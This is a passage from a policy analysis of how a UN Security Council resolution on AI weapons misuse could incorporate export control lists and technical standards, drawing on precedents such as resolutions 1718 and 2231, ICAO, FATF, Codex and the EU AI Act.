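The Council treated the Australia Group's chemical and biological list differently. France had circulated it as S/2006/816 on 12 October, two days before the vote. Peter Burian, the Slovak ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee, explained at the UN Security Council's *5618th meeting* (2007) that the nuclear and missile lists would apply as they stood unless the committee amended or completed them within 14 days, and that the committee was to take the chemical and biological list into account in doing so. On 1 November, Burian informed all UN members that the committee had revised the chemical and biological list and replaced it with S/2006/853. The committee left the nuclear and missile lists unchanged.

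Membership probably explains some of this, because neither Russia nor China belongs to the Australia Group. It can't explain all of it, because China isn't in the missile regime either, yet it accepted that list immediately.

The 14-day rule was well drafted because the nuclear and missile lists would still have applied if the committee had deadlocked. The chemical and biological list became binding only because the committee agreed on it.

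But the Council had turned licensing lists into a ban, which soon caused problems. At the same meeting, in January 2007, France complained that the committee still hadn't clarified that states could supply vaccines, or basic products such as toothpaste that contain traces of embargoed substances like fluoride. Some fluoride compounds are on the Australia Group's list because they are ingredients for the nerve agent sarin. A licensing officer can approve a shipment of toothpaste, but under a ban it needs a written exemption. If the Council banned the supply of models trained on virus genomes, it would likewise block a hospital's diagnostic tool along with the dangerous models, unless the drafters had exempted such tools in advance.

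Resolution 1718 also banned luxury goods, for which there was no existing list to use. The committee left each state to define them, which was easy to agree on, but years later the Security Council began listing some itself. Its *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export* now includes a consolidated list of luxury goods, based partly on resolutions from 2013 and 2016.

A drafter can also use only part of a list. In December 2006, in resolution 1737 on Iran, the Council used particular sections of the same nuclear and missile documents and made exceptions, such as for some light-water reactor equipment. An AI resolution could similarly cite only one entry in a group's list.

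### A renewable reference for Iran

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015 after the nuclear deal with Iran, used a more flexible kind of reference. Annex B required states to get the Council's approval, case by case, before supplying Iran with items on two Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lists, INFCIRC/254/Rev.12/Part 1 and INFCIRC/254/Rev.9/Part 2. A phrase in brackets extended the requirement to later versions of the lists "as updated by the Security Council".

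Those last words made the reference static rather than dynamic. It stayed tied to the same version until the Council approved a newer one, which the Council could do without negotiating a new resolution.

According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018), the Iran sanctions committee and its expert panel ceased to exist after the deal, at Iran's insistence, and the Security Council took over the supervision itself. Each year the Council chose one of its members as a facilitator, as the UN Security Council's *Fourth Six-Month Report of the Facilitator* describes, but the full Council still made the decisions.

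The Council used the clause on 1 August 2017. The announcement, the United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items* (2017), does little more than replace Rev.12 with Rev.13 in Part 1 and Rev.9 with Rev.10 in Part 2. Both new lists were dated 8 November 2016, so the update lag was 266 days from publication, and longer from when the NSG's members agreed the changes.

The Council also applied the same two lists to North Korea, apparently more slowly. Its table of North Korean lists attributes that update to document S/2017/908 but gives no date. The UN numbers Council documents roughly, though not always, in date order, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017) has the lower number S/2017/885. The North Korean update therefore probably came no earlier than 19 October, at least 345 days after publication.

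The Council acted faster in an earlier case. When it tightened sanctions on North Korea on 22 January 2013, after a rocket launch, it applied an NSG list dated 12 November 2012. The Council was already negotiating a resolution, so adding the latest list took no extra effort.

The last column of the table shows how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance would fall during each lag, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate that it falls by a factor of about 3 a year.

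| Target of the measures | NSG list dated | Binding on states from | Update lag | Fall in compute needed over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2013 | 12 November 2012 | 22 January 2013 | 71 days | 1.2 times |
| Iran, 2017 | 8 November 2016 | 1 August 2017 | 266 days | 2.2 times |
| North Korea, 2017 | 8 November 2016 | Probably 19 October 2017 or later | About 345 days or more | 2.8 times or more |

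Three cases are too few to show a trend, but the technical work probably didn't cause the delay, since the experts had finished the lists and the Council only had to change the revision numbers. In August, September and October 2017, the North Korea measures gained four entirely new lists, so the UN could handle technical lists quickly in a crisis. Resolution 2231 set no date by which the Council had to consider a new version. The EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold has the same weakness.

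A nine-month lag does little harm with centrifuges, whose design changes slowly. With AI, if a proposal takes a year to get through the group's yearly cycle and another 266 days to get through the Council, the compute needed for a given level of performance will have fallen almost sevenfold. A compute threshold in the entry would be badly out of date by the time it became binding.

A static reference can also return to force after it has lapsed. The UN sanctions that resolution 2231 had ended returned in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal, though Iran, Russia and China disputed that the sanctions had validly returned. They include resolution 1929 of 9 June 2010, which cites the NSG's dual-use list as INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2. The NSG's next dual-use list is dated 30 June 2010, so the version that returned in 2025 had been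 out of date since three weeks after the original vote. The outdated list matters less because resolution 1929 also covers further items that a state believes could contribute to uranium enrichment. A drafter who includes a way to suspend and restore an AI resolution should say which version of the list returns with it.

### What the lists cover in AI

A legal definition that refers to these lists would cover very little AI today, because none of the four appears to include AI model weights.

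The Australia Group comes closest. Besides the DNA synthesisers mentioned above, it lists software that is made for those machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. This covers a program that runs a listed synthesiser, but not a protein-design model that runs on an ordinary computer and whose results are emailed to a laboratory.

The missile regime lists software specially designed to model or simulate the missiles on its list. A general-purpose AI model that is good at aerodynamics isn't covered, because it isn't specially designed for missiles. Wassenaar has an old entry for "neural computers", but it defines them as hardware that can itself adjust the connections between its components, which excludes neural networks trained on ordinary chips.

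The United States put the weights of some closed models on its own control list in the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which it soon abandoned. No group of states had agreed to that entry.

The groups could write new entries, but standard exemptions would limit what those entries cover. The lists generally leave out software "in the public domain", meaning software released without restrictions on sharing it further. Model weights that anyone may download and share would probably fall under this exemption. In a resolution against weapons misuse, the exemption would leave out the models that a terrorist can get most easily, so the drafter would have to state that it doesn't apply.

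Export lists also apply to transfers, usually across a border, and someone who uses a chatbot never receives the software. The US Commerce Department, for example, has long held that letting a foreign customer use software remotely is not in itself an export of the software. A chatbot's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained specific unpublished information needed to produce a listed item. But a rule that covered only the answer wouldn't require the company to test the model or protect its weights.

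Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking software suggests how hard it would be to write a good AI entry. In December 2013 its members added entries on tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences and take its data or change how it runs. The intended targets were companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered the tools and information they shared to find and fix weaknesses. In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries to exempt disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Correcting these few lines took four years, at a time when the group was working normally.

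An entry on AI for biology would face a similar problem, because designing vaccines requires many of the same abilities as altering a virus. Most of the experts in these groups specialize in laboratory equipment, missiles or nuclear engineering, so the groups would need other experts to judge a language model.

There is a better use for the lists as they stand. They say little about AI, but they say a lot about what a weapon-maker would want help with. The annex could define a model by its capability and refer to a list for the materials in question:

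"Covered AI includes any model that, in the tests in this annex, materially helps a user produce an agent on the Australia Group's lists of pathogens and toxins, in the version of 1 March 2027 or any later version the Council has approved."

Here the Australia Group, which has decades of experience with pathogens and toxins, decides only which of them matter, and the annex deals with the AI. When the group adds a virus, evaluators know what to test for next. But a model could help someone design a pathogen that is on no list, so the annex would need a separate test for new biological agents. The drafter should also give developers some time after each addition, because it could bring models already in use under the definition.

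### The blockage in Wassenaar

General-purpose AI software would fit most naturally in Wassenaar, which already covers computers, chips and encryption. But Wassenaar is also the most deadlocked of these groups. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 it has blocked most substantial additions to the list. The members have continued to agree on minor changes, but they have failed to adopt controls that most of them wanted on several important technologies.

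Some of those members then adopted controls on their own. Spain added several of the blocked items to its national list in 2023, and France and the United Kingdom took similar steps in 2024. In September 2024 the United States issued controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items, and made trade easier for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

The EU followed in September 2025, when the European Commission adopted an update of the common EU list of dual-use items. The update, which took effect in November, added items that EU governments had supported in Wassenaar but that the group had not adopted, including quantum computers, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing chips. Until then, the EU list had mostly followed what the groups agreed. The new entries cover hardware used for AI but not AI models.

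A Security Council resolution that cited only the Wassenaar list would cover none of this. The footnote in resolution 1540 also covers national lists, but that means the same chip can be a "related material" in Spain and uncontrolled in a state whose list only copies the Wassenaar list.

Citing the EU list directly would avoid Wassenaar's consensus rule, but Russia and China would have to accept whatever the EU decided, and they would veto that.

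If the Council keeps the right to approve each version, every update needs two approvals, first from the group and then from the Council, whichever group the drafter picks. In the NSG, Russia and China can block a new entry before it reaches the Council, but an entry they have accepted there should pass the Council easily. They have no vote in the Australia Group, so its members can agree on an entry more easily, but either government can then veto it in the Council. A fully dynamic reference to the Australia Group's lists would remove the Council vote, so neither government is likely to accept one.

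### States that have no vote in the groups

Russia and China can at least protect themselves in the Council, but most states can't. The NSG leaves out 145 of the UN's 193 members, the Australia Group and Wassenaar 151 each, and the missile regime 158. If the Council automatically adopted the groups' lists, all of these states would have to obey rules that they had no part in writing and that the groups' members could change whenever they liked.

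Governments made this kind of objection before the Council adopted resolution 1540. India told the Council in April 2004 that it would not accept standards prescribed from outside on matters that belonged to its own parliament. It joined three of the four groups between 2016 and 2018, which suggests that it minded being excluded at least as much as it minded the lists. India is still outside the NSG, where China has opposed its application, but it has had to apply NSG lists to North Korea and Iran because the Council adopted them.

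Many developing countries complain more broadly that rich states use these groups to keep useful technology to themselves. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted, by a divided vote, a resolution proposed by China that criticised undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. Controls on AI would make the complaint much stronger, because almost every country wants to use AI models, while few want to buy gas centrifuges. An overbroad list entry could affect their hospitals and universities.

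Defenders of the lists answer that resolution 1540 doesn't force anyone to use them. According to *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, a chapter by the World Trade Organization's secretariat that UN officials reviewed, the committee overseeing the resolution merely recognises that several treaties, organisations and arrangements have already produced public lists.

Many states outside the groups have copied their lists. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, based their lists of dual-use items largely on the EU's, which combines the lists of all four groups. This is sensible for a small country, which may not have the experts to write its own list and whose exporters benefit from using the same categories as their customers.

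The reply works for resolution 1540 but not for a binding dynamic reference. A government that copies a list chooses the date, can leave out entries it dislikes, and can stop copying. Under a dynamic reference it loses all three choices. If the list is public, the government can read it in time to comply but still can't influence its contents.

A drawback of the voluntary approach is that nobody enforces it. The 1540 Committee's experts keep a table for each state that records, among other things, whether it has control lists. According to the WTO's chapter, these tables exist to organise assistance and do not measure compliance. If a state's list were ten years old, an AI developer or a smuggler could exploit its gaps, and the committee could do little more than offer help.

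Having the Council approve each version, as in resolution 2231, is a reasonable compromise. It gives a say to the ten elected members, who always include several states from outside the groups. The other 178 UN members still have none. The Council could partly make up for this by publishing each proposed AI entry for sixty days before it decides, so that governments and companies everywhere can point out what the drafters have overlooked. At the rate of progress used above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.2 in that time. That seems an acceptable delay if it helps find ordinary products that an entry would ban by mistake before the ban takes effect.

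## Referring to documents of technical standards bodies

Export control lists identify dangerous pathogens, but none describes how to test whether an AI model would help someone make one. Documents that describe test methods usually come from technical standards bodies, where engineers and officials agree on specifications such as the size of a shipping container or the way to measure lead in paint. Standards are normally voluntary until a law refers to them.

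A standards body could define terms used in a definition of covered AI, such as "model" and "fine-tuning", or specify how to count training compute or run a capability test. It could also set the capability threshold itself, the test result above which a model is covered.

Vocabulary, counting methods and test protocols are matters of measurement, which engineers can check by seeing whether two laboratories that follow the same document get the same answer. A threshold is a policy choice, because whoever sets it must weigh the danger of a weapon against the burden of controls, and no experiment can settle that. In drink-driving law, for example, engineers specify how a breath-testing machine must work, while politicians set the limit, which is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath in England and 22 in Scotland.

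How computing is measured still affects who is covered. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP in its final training run, 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 2 × 10^25 on a run that failed. The model is below the threshold if only the final run counts, but if all three uses count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. In recital 111 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers included the computing used to generate artificial data but didn't mention failed runs.

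Test protocols give a standards body even more discretion over which models are covered. If a model gives a correct laboratory procedure in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will give at least one correct procedure in ten attempts about 65% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the model is covered if the protocol allows ten attempts and exempt if it allows one. Evaluators should therefore run a new protocol on existing models, and publish which ones would become covered or exempt, before it is given legal force.

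### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which are government agencies in some countries, such as China, and private organisations in others, such as the United States. Each participating country has one vote, and a final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. No country has a veto, so SC 42 can reach decisions more easily than the export control groups can. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council take part in SC 42.

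SC 42 published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It later began work on an amendment for generative AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The committee doesn't appear to have published a method for counting training compute or a test of weapons-related skills. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years to develop. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 27-fold in that time.

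CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their members are the standards bodies of more than thirty European countries, and the larger countries' votes count for more. Their AI committee mostly writes standards that help companies comply with EU law.

The national AI safety or security institutes know the most about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, by agreement with the developers. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests, and in December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It has no procedure for adopting a binding standard, and neither China nor Russia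 was among its founders.

Maldonado wants the US Congress to direct the American centre to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector, and to design a process for updating it. That could work well for American law, but in a Security Council resolution the same approach would give one permanent member control of the definition, and the other four would be unlikely to agree. Governments also reorganise these institutes when their priorities change. The American centre, for example, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

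The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its forty members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They summarise research in policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" reports, and their mandate is limited to non-military AI. They could therefore publish evidence that a threshold was out of date, but choosing a new one would exceed their mandate.

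| Body | Who decides | Permanent Council members taking part | What it could best supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | All five | Vocabulary and counting methods |
| CEN and CENELEC | European standards bodies, with weighted votes | France, UK | Methods of complying with EU law |
| Network of AI institutes | Members cooperate without a formal vote | France, UK, US | Test protocols |
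| UN scientific panel | Forty experts | None, as members serve as individuals | Evidence that a threshold is out of date |

### Passenger data and the aviation standards

The UN Security Council has already tied a binding duty to another organisation's standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states that writes the technical rules for international flights. In 2014 the Security Council called upon states to make airlines send the authorities advance passenger information, which is mostly what appears in a passport. ICAO made this a standard for its members from 23 October 2017. Two months later, acting under Chapter VII, the Security Council decided in *Resolution 2396 (2017)* that every state "shall require" airlines to provide the data.

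The Council moved faster on passenger name records, the details that airlines and travel agents collect when someone books a flight. In July 2017 it only called on states to develop the ability to use these records, and Japan's delegate said this was the first resolution to do so, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. In December the Council made developing that ability compulsory. The American representative welcomed the fact that "All countries, not just a few" would now develop it, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017).

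ICAO had guidelines on these records at the time but no full standard. The Council still decided that states must collect and analyse them "in furtherance of ICAO standards and recommended practices". In the same paragraph, it urged ICAO to write a standard for collecting, using and protecting the data. ICAO's new standards became applicable on 28 February 2021, more than three years later. If a test for AI models took that long, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 33-fold before the test was ready.

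States could start work without the standard because the Council had written the main duty into the resolution. The Council also required "full respect for human rights", but ICAO still had to write the detailed rules on protecting travellers' data. The civil liberties group EDRi criticised the result in *UN Security Council mandates worldwide air traveller profiling* (2018). An AI resolution with the same gap might oblige states to screen the users of AI models years before anyone had agreed on how to handle their conversations.

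As with the footnote in resolution 1540, the Council didn't date its reference to ICAO's standards, so later standards probably count too. It also called upon states to work within ICAO to keep the aviation security standards up to date. That is a sensible way to influence an outside body without taking over its work, but it depends on almost every state belonging to that body. ICAO's members are governments that have already accepted a treaty on aviation. AI has no comparable organisation. SC 42 comes closest, but many countries don't participate in it, and a private body represents some of those that do.

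### Why the Council only urges states to follow the financial standards

The Financial Action Task Force has about forty members and writes recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In resolution 1617 of 2005 and resolution 2462 of 2019, the Security Council "strongly urges" all states to implement these recommendations but does not order them to. Resolution 2462 also contains a binding duty to make financing terrorism a serious crime, but the Council wrote that duty itself and used the weaker verb for the task force's detailed recommendations.

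The verb "urges", like "calls upon", creates no legal duty. If the Council "decides" on a duty, that duty overrides conflicting treaties, and a government can cite it when its own parliament hesitates.

Merely urging states to follow the task force's recommendations has worked better than one might expect, because the task force can apply pressure of its own. It publishes lists of countries with poor controls, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, mostly through regional bodies. No organisation can put similar pressure on a country with poor controls on AI, so an AI resolution that only urged states to follow a standard would probably achieve much less.

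A standard is easier to update when states are urged rather than required to follow it. In October 2018 the Financial Action Task Force extended its recommendations to cryptocurrencies and the companies that trade them, and five months later the UN Security Council urged states to implement the revised recommendations. Countries outside the task force had little reason to resist, since they took on no new legal duty.

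A drafter can use both "shall" and "are urged to" for the same standard: "States shall count training compute by the method in Standard A, in the edition of 1 March 2028, and are urged to use any later edition." States and companies that want the newer method can adopt it at once, but the binding version changes only when the Committee approves the change. The dated edition also suits countries such as the United States, where regulators may not cite a standard in a way that automatically includes future versions (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023, *Defining “Frontier AI”*).

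### How long the EU's AI standards have taken

The EU AI Act has general rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Lawmakers left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the rules the standard covers.

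| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| 31 August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect |

CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" by September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025) reports that by April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026. The Commission nevertheless issued its new request in June, and the decision sets a deadline of August 2025, only ten weeks later. Slides published by the Council of the European Union instead give August 2026, which would have been more realistic.

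In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package to speed up the development of standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The first AI Act standard to appear was EN 18286, on how a company should organise quality management for its AI systems. It covers one of the ten topics the Commission requested. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", and Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of its adoption and entry into force. When Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) described it in early December, it still appeared to be the only AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal.

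The process took nearly 41 months from the first request in May 2023 to legal effect, long enough for the compute needed for a given capability to fall about 42-fold. This measure is harsh, because the AI Act was still a proposal when the request was made and the standards had to match the final law. Counting from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, the delay was 26 months and the fall about 11-fold. Revising an existing standard should also be quicker than writing the first one on a new subject. But the last step, from adoption to legal effect, took 94 days even though the technical work was already finished.

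The EU relies on standards bodies more than almost anyone, but it has not asked them to define covered AI. The ten topics all deal with what the developer of a covered system must do, such as keeping logs or protecting the system against hackers. EU lawmakers wrote the categories of covered AI themselves and gave the Commission limited powers to adjust them, including by delegated act.

### What happened when the standards were late

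The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In recital 40, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

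Companies had a fair argument for postponement, since it is expensive to comply with a general rule and then redo the work when the detailed standard appears. But the delay meant that the standards writers, who had not been given the power to do so, had in effect changed when the law applied.

The Commission proposed that the duties start some time after the standards and other guidance were ready, but no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Lawmakers kept the dates and dropped the link to the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. That was the better choice, because if a duty begins only when a standard is ready, anyone who dislikes the duty has a reason to keep arguing about the standard.

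The AI Act already had a fallback in Article 41, under which the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption that it complies. By July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines in the Commission's requests, but the lawmakers listed common specifications as late too in recital 40.

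The backstop failed because the Commission was free not to use it, and because somebody would still have had to write the specifications from scratch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers have since required the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, but they again set no date.

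An AI resolution needs a fallback rule that applies without any further decision. The annex could include a simple method from the first day, with a provision such as: "Until the Committee approves a standard for counting training compute, States shall use the method in Part B of this annex." Part B could be a page long and would be cruder than a finished standard, but the duty could start on time, and States would still have a working rule if there were a deadlock over the standard.

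### How food standards changed when they gained legal force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the 1960s, writes international food standards. Governments could largely choose whether to follow them until 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work under agreements that gave the standards legal weight. A country whose food safety rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the WTO's food safety agreement, while a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. Another WTO agreement requires countries to use international standards as the basis for technical rules, including labeling rules, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

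Peru used the agreement on technical rules against the EU in a dispute over sardines. An EU regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru exported a related Pacific fish. Under a Codex standard first adopted in 1978, it could call this fish sardines if it added a word such as "Pacific". The EU argued, among other things, that a Codex standard should count only if the members had adopted it by consensus. The WTO's appeal judges rejected that argument in 2002, and Peru won. The EU therefore had to change its law partly because of a text that governments had agreed as voluntary guidance.

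Referring to an existing AI standard could cause the same kind of surprise. SC 42's experts, for example, did not write their vocabulary for a Security Council resolution. They might have argued about the definition of "AI system" for much longer if they had known it would decide which companies had to guard their models against terrorists.

Codex members argued for longer once more depended on the result. The United States and other meat exporters wanted Codex to set a maximum residue level in meat for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, because that would make it easier to challenge import restrictions in places such as China and Europe, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains. When Codex failed to agree in 2011, the US Trade Representative's office complained about "political considerations". Members adopted the limits in July 2012 by 69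 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the limit for muscle as 10 micrograms per kilogram.

Independent experts had already assessed the science, so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether to accept the drug at all. EU governments formally regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a majority of two instead of by consensus, according to 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry website. The EU kept its ban on the drug.

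The head of the American Feed Industry Association, by contrast, supported the vote and said that "the focus on food safety and science has prevailed" after more than five years, as reported in All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). He also said it was only the third vote in Codex's 49-year history. At the same session the members adopted more than twenty other new standards, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). So legal force slowed down and politicised the few decisions on which a lot of money depended, but it did not ruin Codex as a whole.

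In AI, those would be the decisions about thresholds. If SC 42 had to decide what test result makes a model dangerous, governments and companies would send negotiators as well as engineers, and their arguments could also delay work on the vocabulary and the counting methods. Leaving the threshold to the Committee protects the standards body as well as the states. It won't keep politics out completely, because a company just above the threshold will still prefer a counting method that puts it below.

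### Industry influence and access to the text

Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards. These companies know how the technology works and can afford to pay staff to attend meetings for several years, which small charities and poor countries usually can't. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

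The standards bodies have some good replies to concerns about industry influence. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN and CENELEC have also set up a task group on inclusiveness. The European Commission checks the substance of each standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*, so industry experts don't make the final decision. A test protocol written without anyone from the AI companies would probably contain technical mistakes.

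Speed makes the problem worse, though. A small group of already active experts can finish a late draft sooner, but newcomers have less chance to influence it. For a weapons resolution, the Committee should have evaluators who take no money from the developers under test check each proposed protocol. The institutes are better able to do this than SC 42, since many of their staff work for governments and have tested models themselves.

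Critics also complain that people often have to buy the standards a law refers to. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue page, offers EN 18286 for sale. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work and that most buyers are companies, for whom the price is small. A student or a start-up in a poor country may object to the price, particularly if the document determines whether their model is legal.

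Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this practice in the EU. They asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission on 5 March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It held that harmonised standards of this kind form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

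The judgment concerned requests for documents held by EU institutions. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require standards bodies to stop selling them, and it has no force at the UN. A drafter should therefore make free publication a condition of approval: "The Committee shall approve only standards that anyone may read without charge." If the standards body would lose income, the states that want the standard could pay the body a fixed sum.

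The questions in a weapons test can't be published, because they would help a terrorist and because developers could train their models to fail them. For airport security, ICAO publishes the standards that states must meet but restricts access to the manual that explains in detail how to meet them. An AI standard could likewise make the counting rules, the number of attempts and the scoring method public while a few approved evaluators keep the questions secret.

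## Keeping an annex through a Security Council committee

Somebody has to approve each change to the annex. The UN Security Council normally gives this kind of work to a committee with the same fifteen member states as the Council. Its committee on North Korea, called the 1718 Committee after the resolution that created it, has kept lists of banned technology since October 2006. The committee worked quickly when the Council gave it a deadline of a few weeks, but it seems to have issued no new technical list since 2017.

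### How the committee decides

The 1718 Committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, but the members don't have to meet to decide. Under a no-objection procedure, they receive a proposal in writing, and it passes if nobody objects within five working days. The period can be shorter in urgent cases, though usually not under two working days, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018). A member that wants more time can place a hold, which suspends the proposal without rejecting it. A hold normally lasts no more than six months, and a member can ask for up to three more months in "extraordinary circumstances".

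Suppose an AI committee used the same rules and France proposed a lower compute threshold. If no member objected, the new number could be in the annex a week later. If one government placed a hold and then extended it, it could delay the proposal for nine months and still reject it at the end. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.3 in that time.

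A change is in one respect harder to pass in the Committee than in the Council, because any one of the fifteen members can block it, including the ten elected members, who have no veto in the Council. An elected member that was outvoted on the AI resolution could therefore stop every later change to the resolution's annex.

The Committee can make changes with little effort. Nobody has to negotiate a resolution, make a speech or vote in public, and a government with no opinion can stay silent. Privacy also makes it easy to obstruct a change, because the Committee doesn't normally announce who has placed a hold. Outsiders tend to find out only in prominent cases. In January 2022, for instance, the United States proposed adding five North Koreans to the sanctions list after a run of missile tests, and China and Russia put the proposal on hold.

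Even choosing a committee's chair and adopting its rules can take months. The Council's members share out the committee chairs each year, and at the end of January 2025 they were still negotiating, which left the 1718 Committee without a chair. Security Council Report's *February 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) warned that the Council might have to postpone its regular briefing on the Committee's work. The Committee also spent its first eight months without written rules. The United States had asked for them by the end of January 2007, and the Committee adopted them on 20 June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Committee Adopts Guidelines* (2007). A drafter could avoid both problems by putting the procedure in the AI resolution and saying who acts as chair until the members agree on one.

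### The fourteen days in 2006

Resolution 1718 gave the Committee 14 days, until 28 October 2006, to revise the lists of banned items. The members agreed on a chair on 20 October and first met on 23 October, which left five days. The chair, Peter Burian, announced the new chemical and biological list to all UN members on 1 November, four days after the deadline. In his January briefing to the UN Security Council, he didn't say when the Committee had agreed the list, so it may have met the deadline and published the list a few days later.

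Missing the deadline wouldn't have mattered much, because the Council had also given the Committee a lasting power to specify further items. A drafter should include the same lasting power to revise an AI annex. If that power ended with the deadline, a committee that agreed on changes on day 15 would have no authority to make them.

The Committee could start from the Australia Group list that France had circulated, but the resulting document still needed changes. The UN reissued it within a week for technical reasons and published a correction on 14 November, a month after the resolution.

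The Committee's list, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 November 2006 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (2006), exempted botulinum toxin in approved medicines, such as Botox. But it included sodium fluoride, a common ingredient of toothpaste, without a minimum concentration, which is why France was soon complaining about toothpaste. It also included fermenters of under 20 litres "with special emphasis on aggregate orders". The Australia Group had used those words to advise companies on what to watch for, but they don't work in a ban because a customs officer can't tell from them which fermenter to stop.

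An AI committee with two weeks to write its first annex would make the same kind of mistakes. It might exempt hospital software but overlook the models that breweries use to improve their yeast. The resolution should therefore set a second date for corrections, perhaps two months after the first.

The Committee slowed down after the deadline. By 11 January 2007 its members had proposed further changes to all three technical lists. The American delegate said that several proposals were still unresolved, and the French delegate said the Committee had not been able to discuss them in detail.

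After North Korea tested a second nuclear device in May 2009, the Council again set the Committee a deadline, this time of 30 days, in resolution 1874. If the Committee had not acted by then, the Council would act itself within a week of receiving the Committee's report. The Committee decided on 16 July, 34 days after the resolution. It added only a type of graphite and a strong synthetic fibre to the technical lists.

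### Deadlines with a backstop

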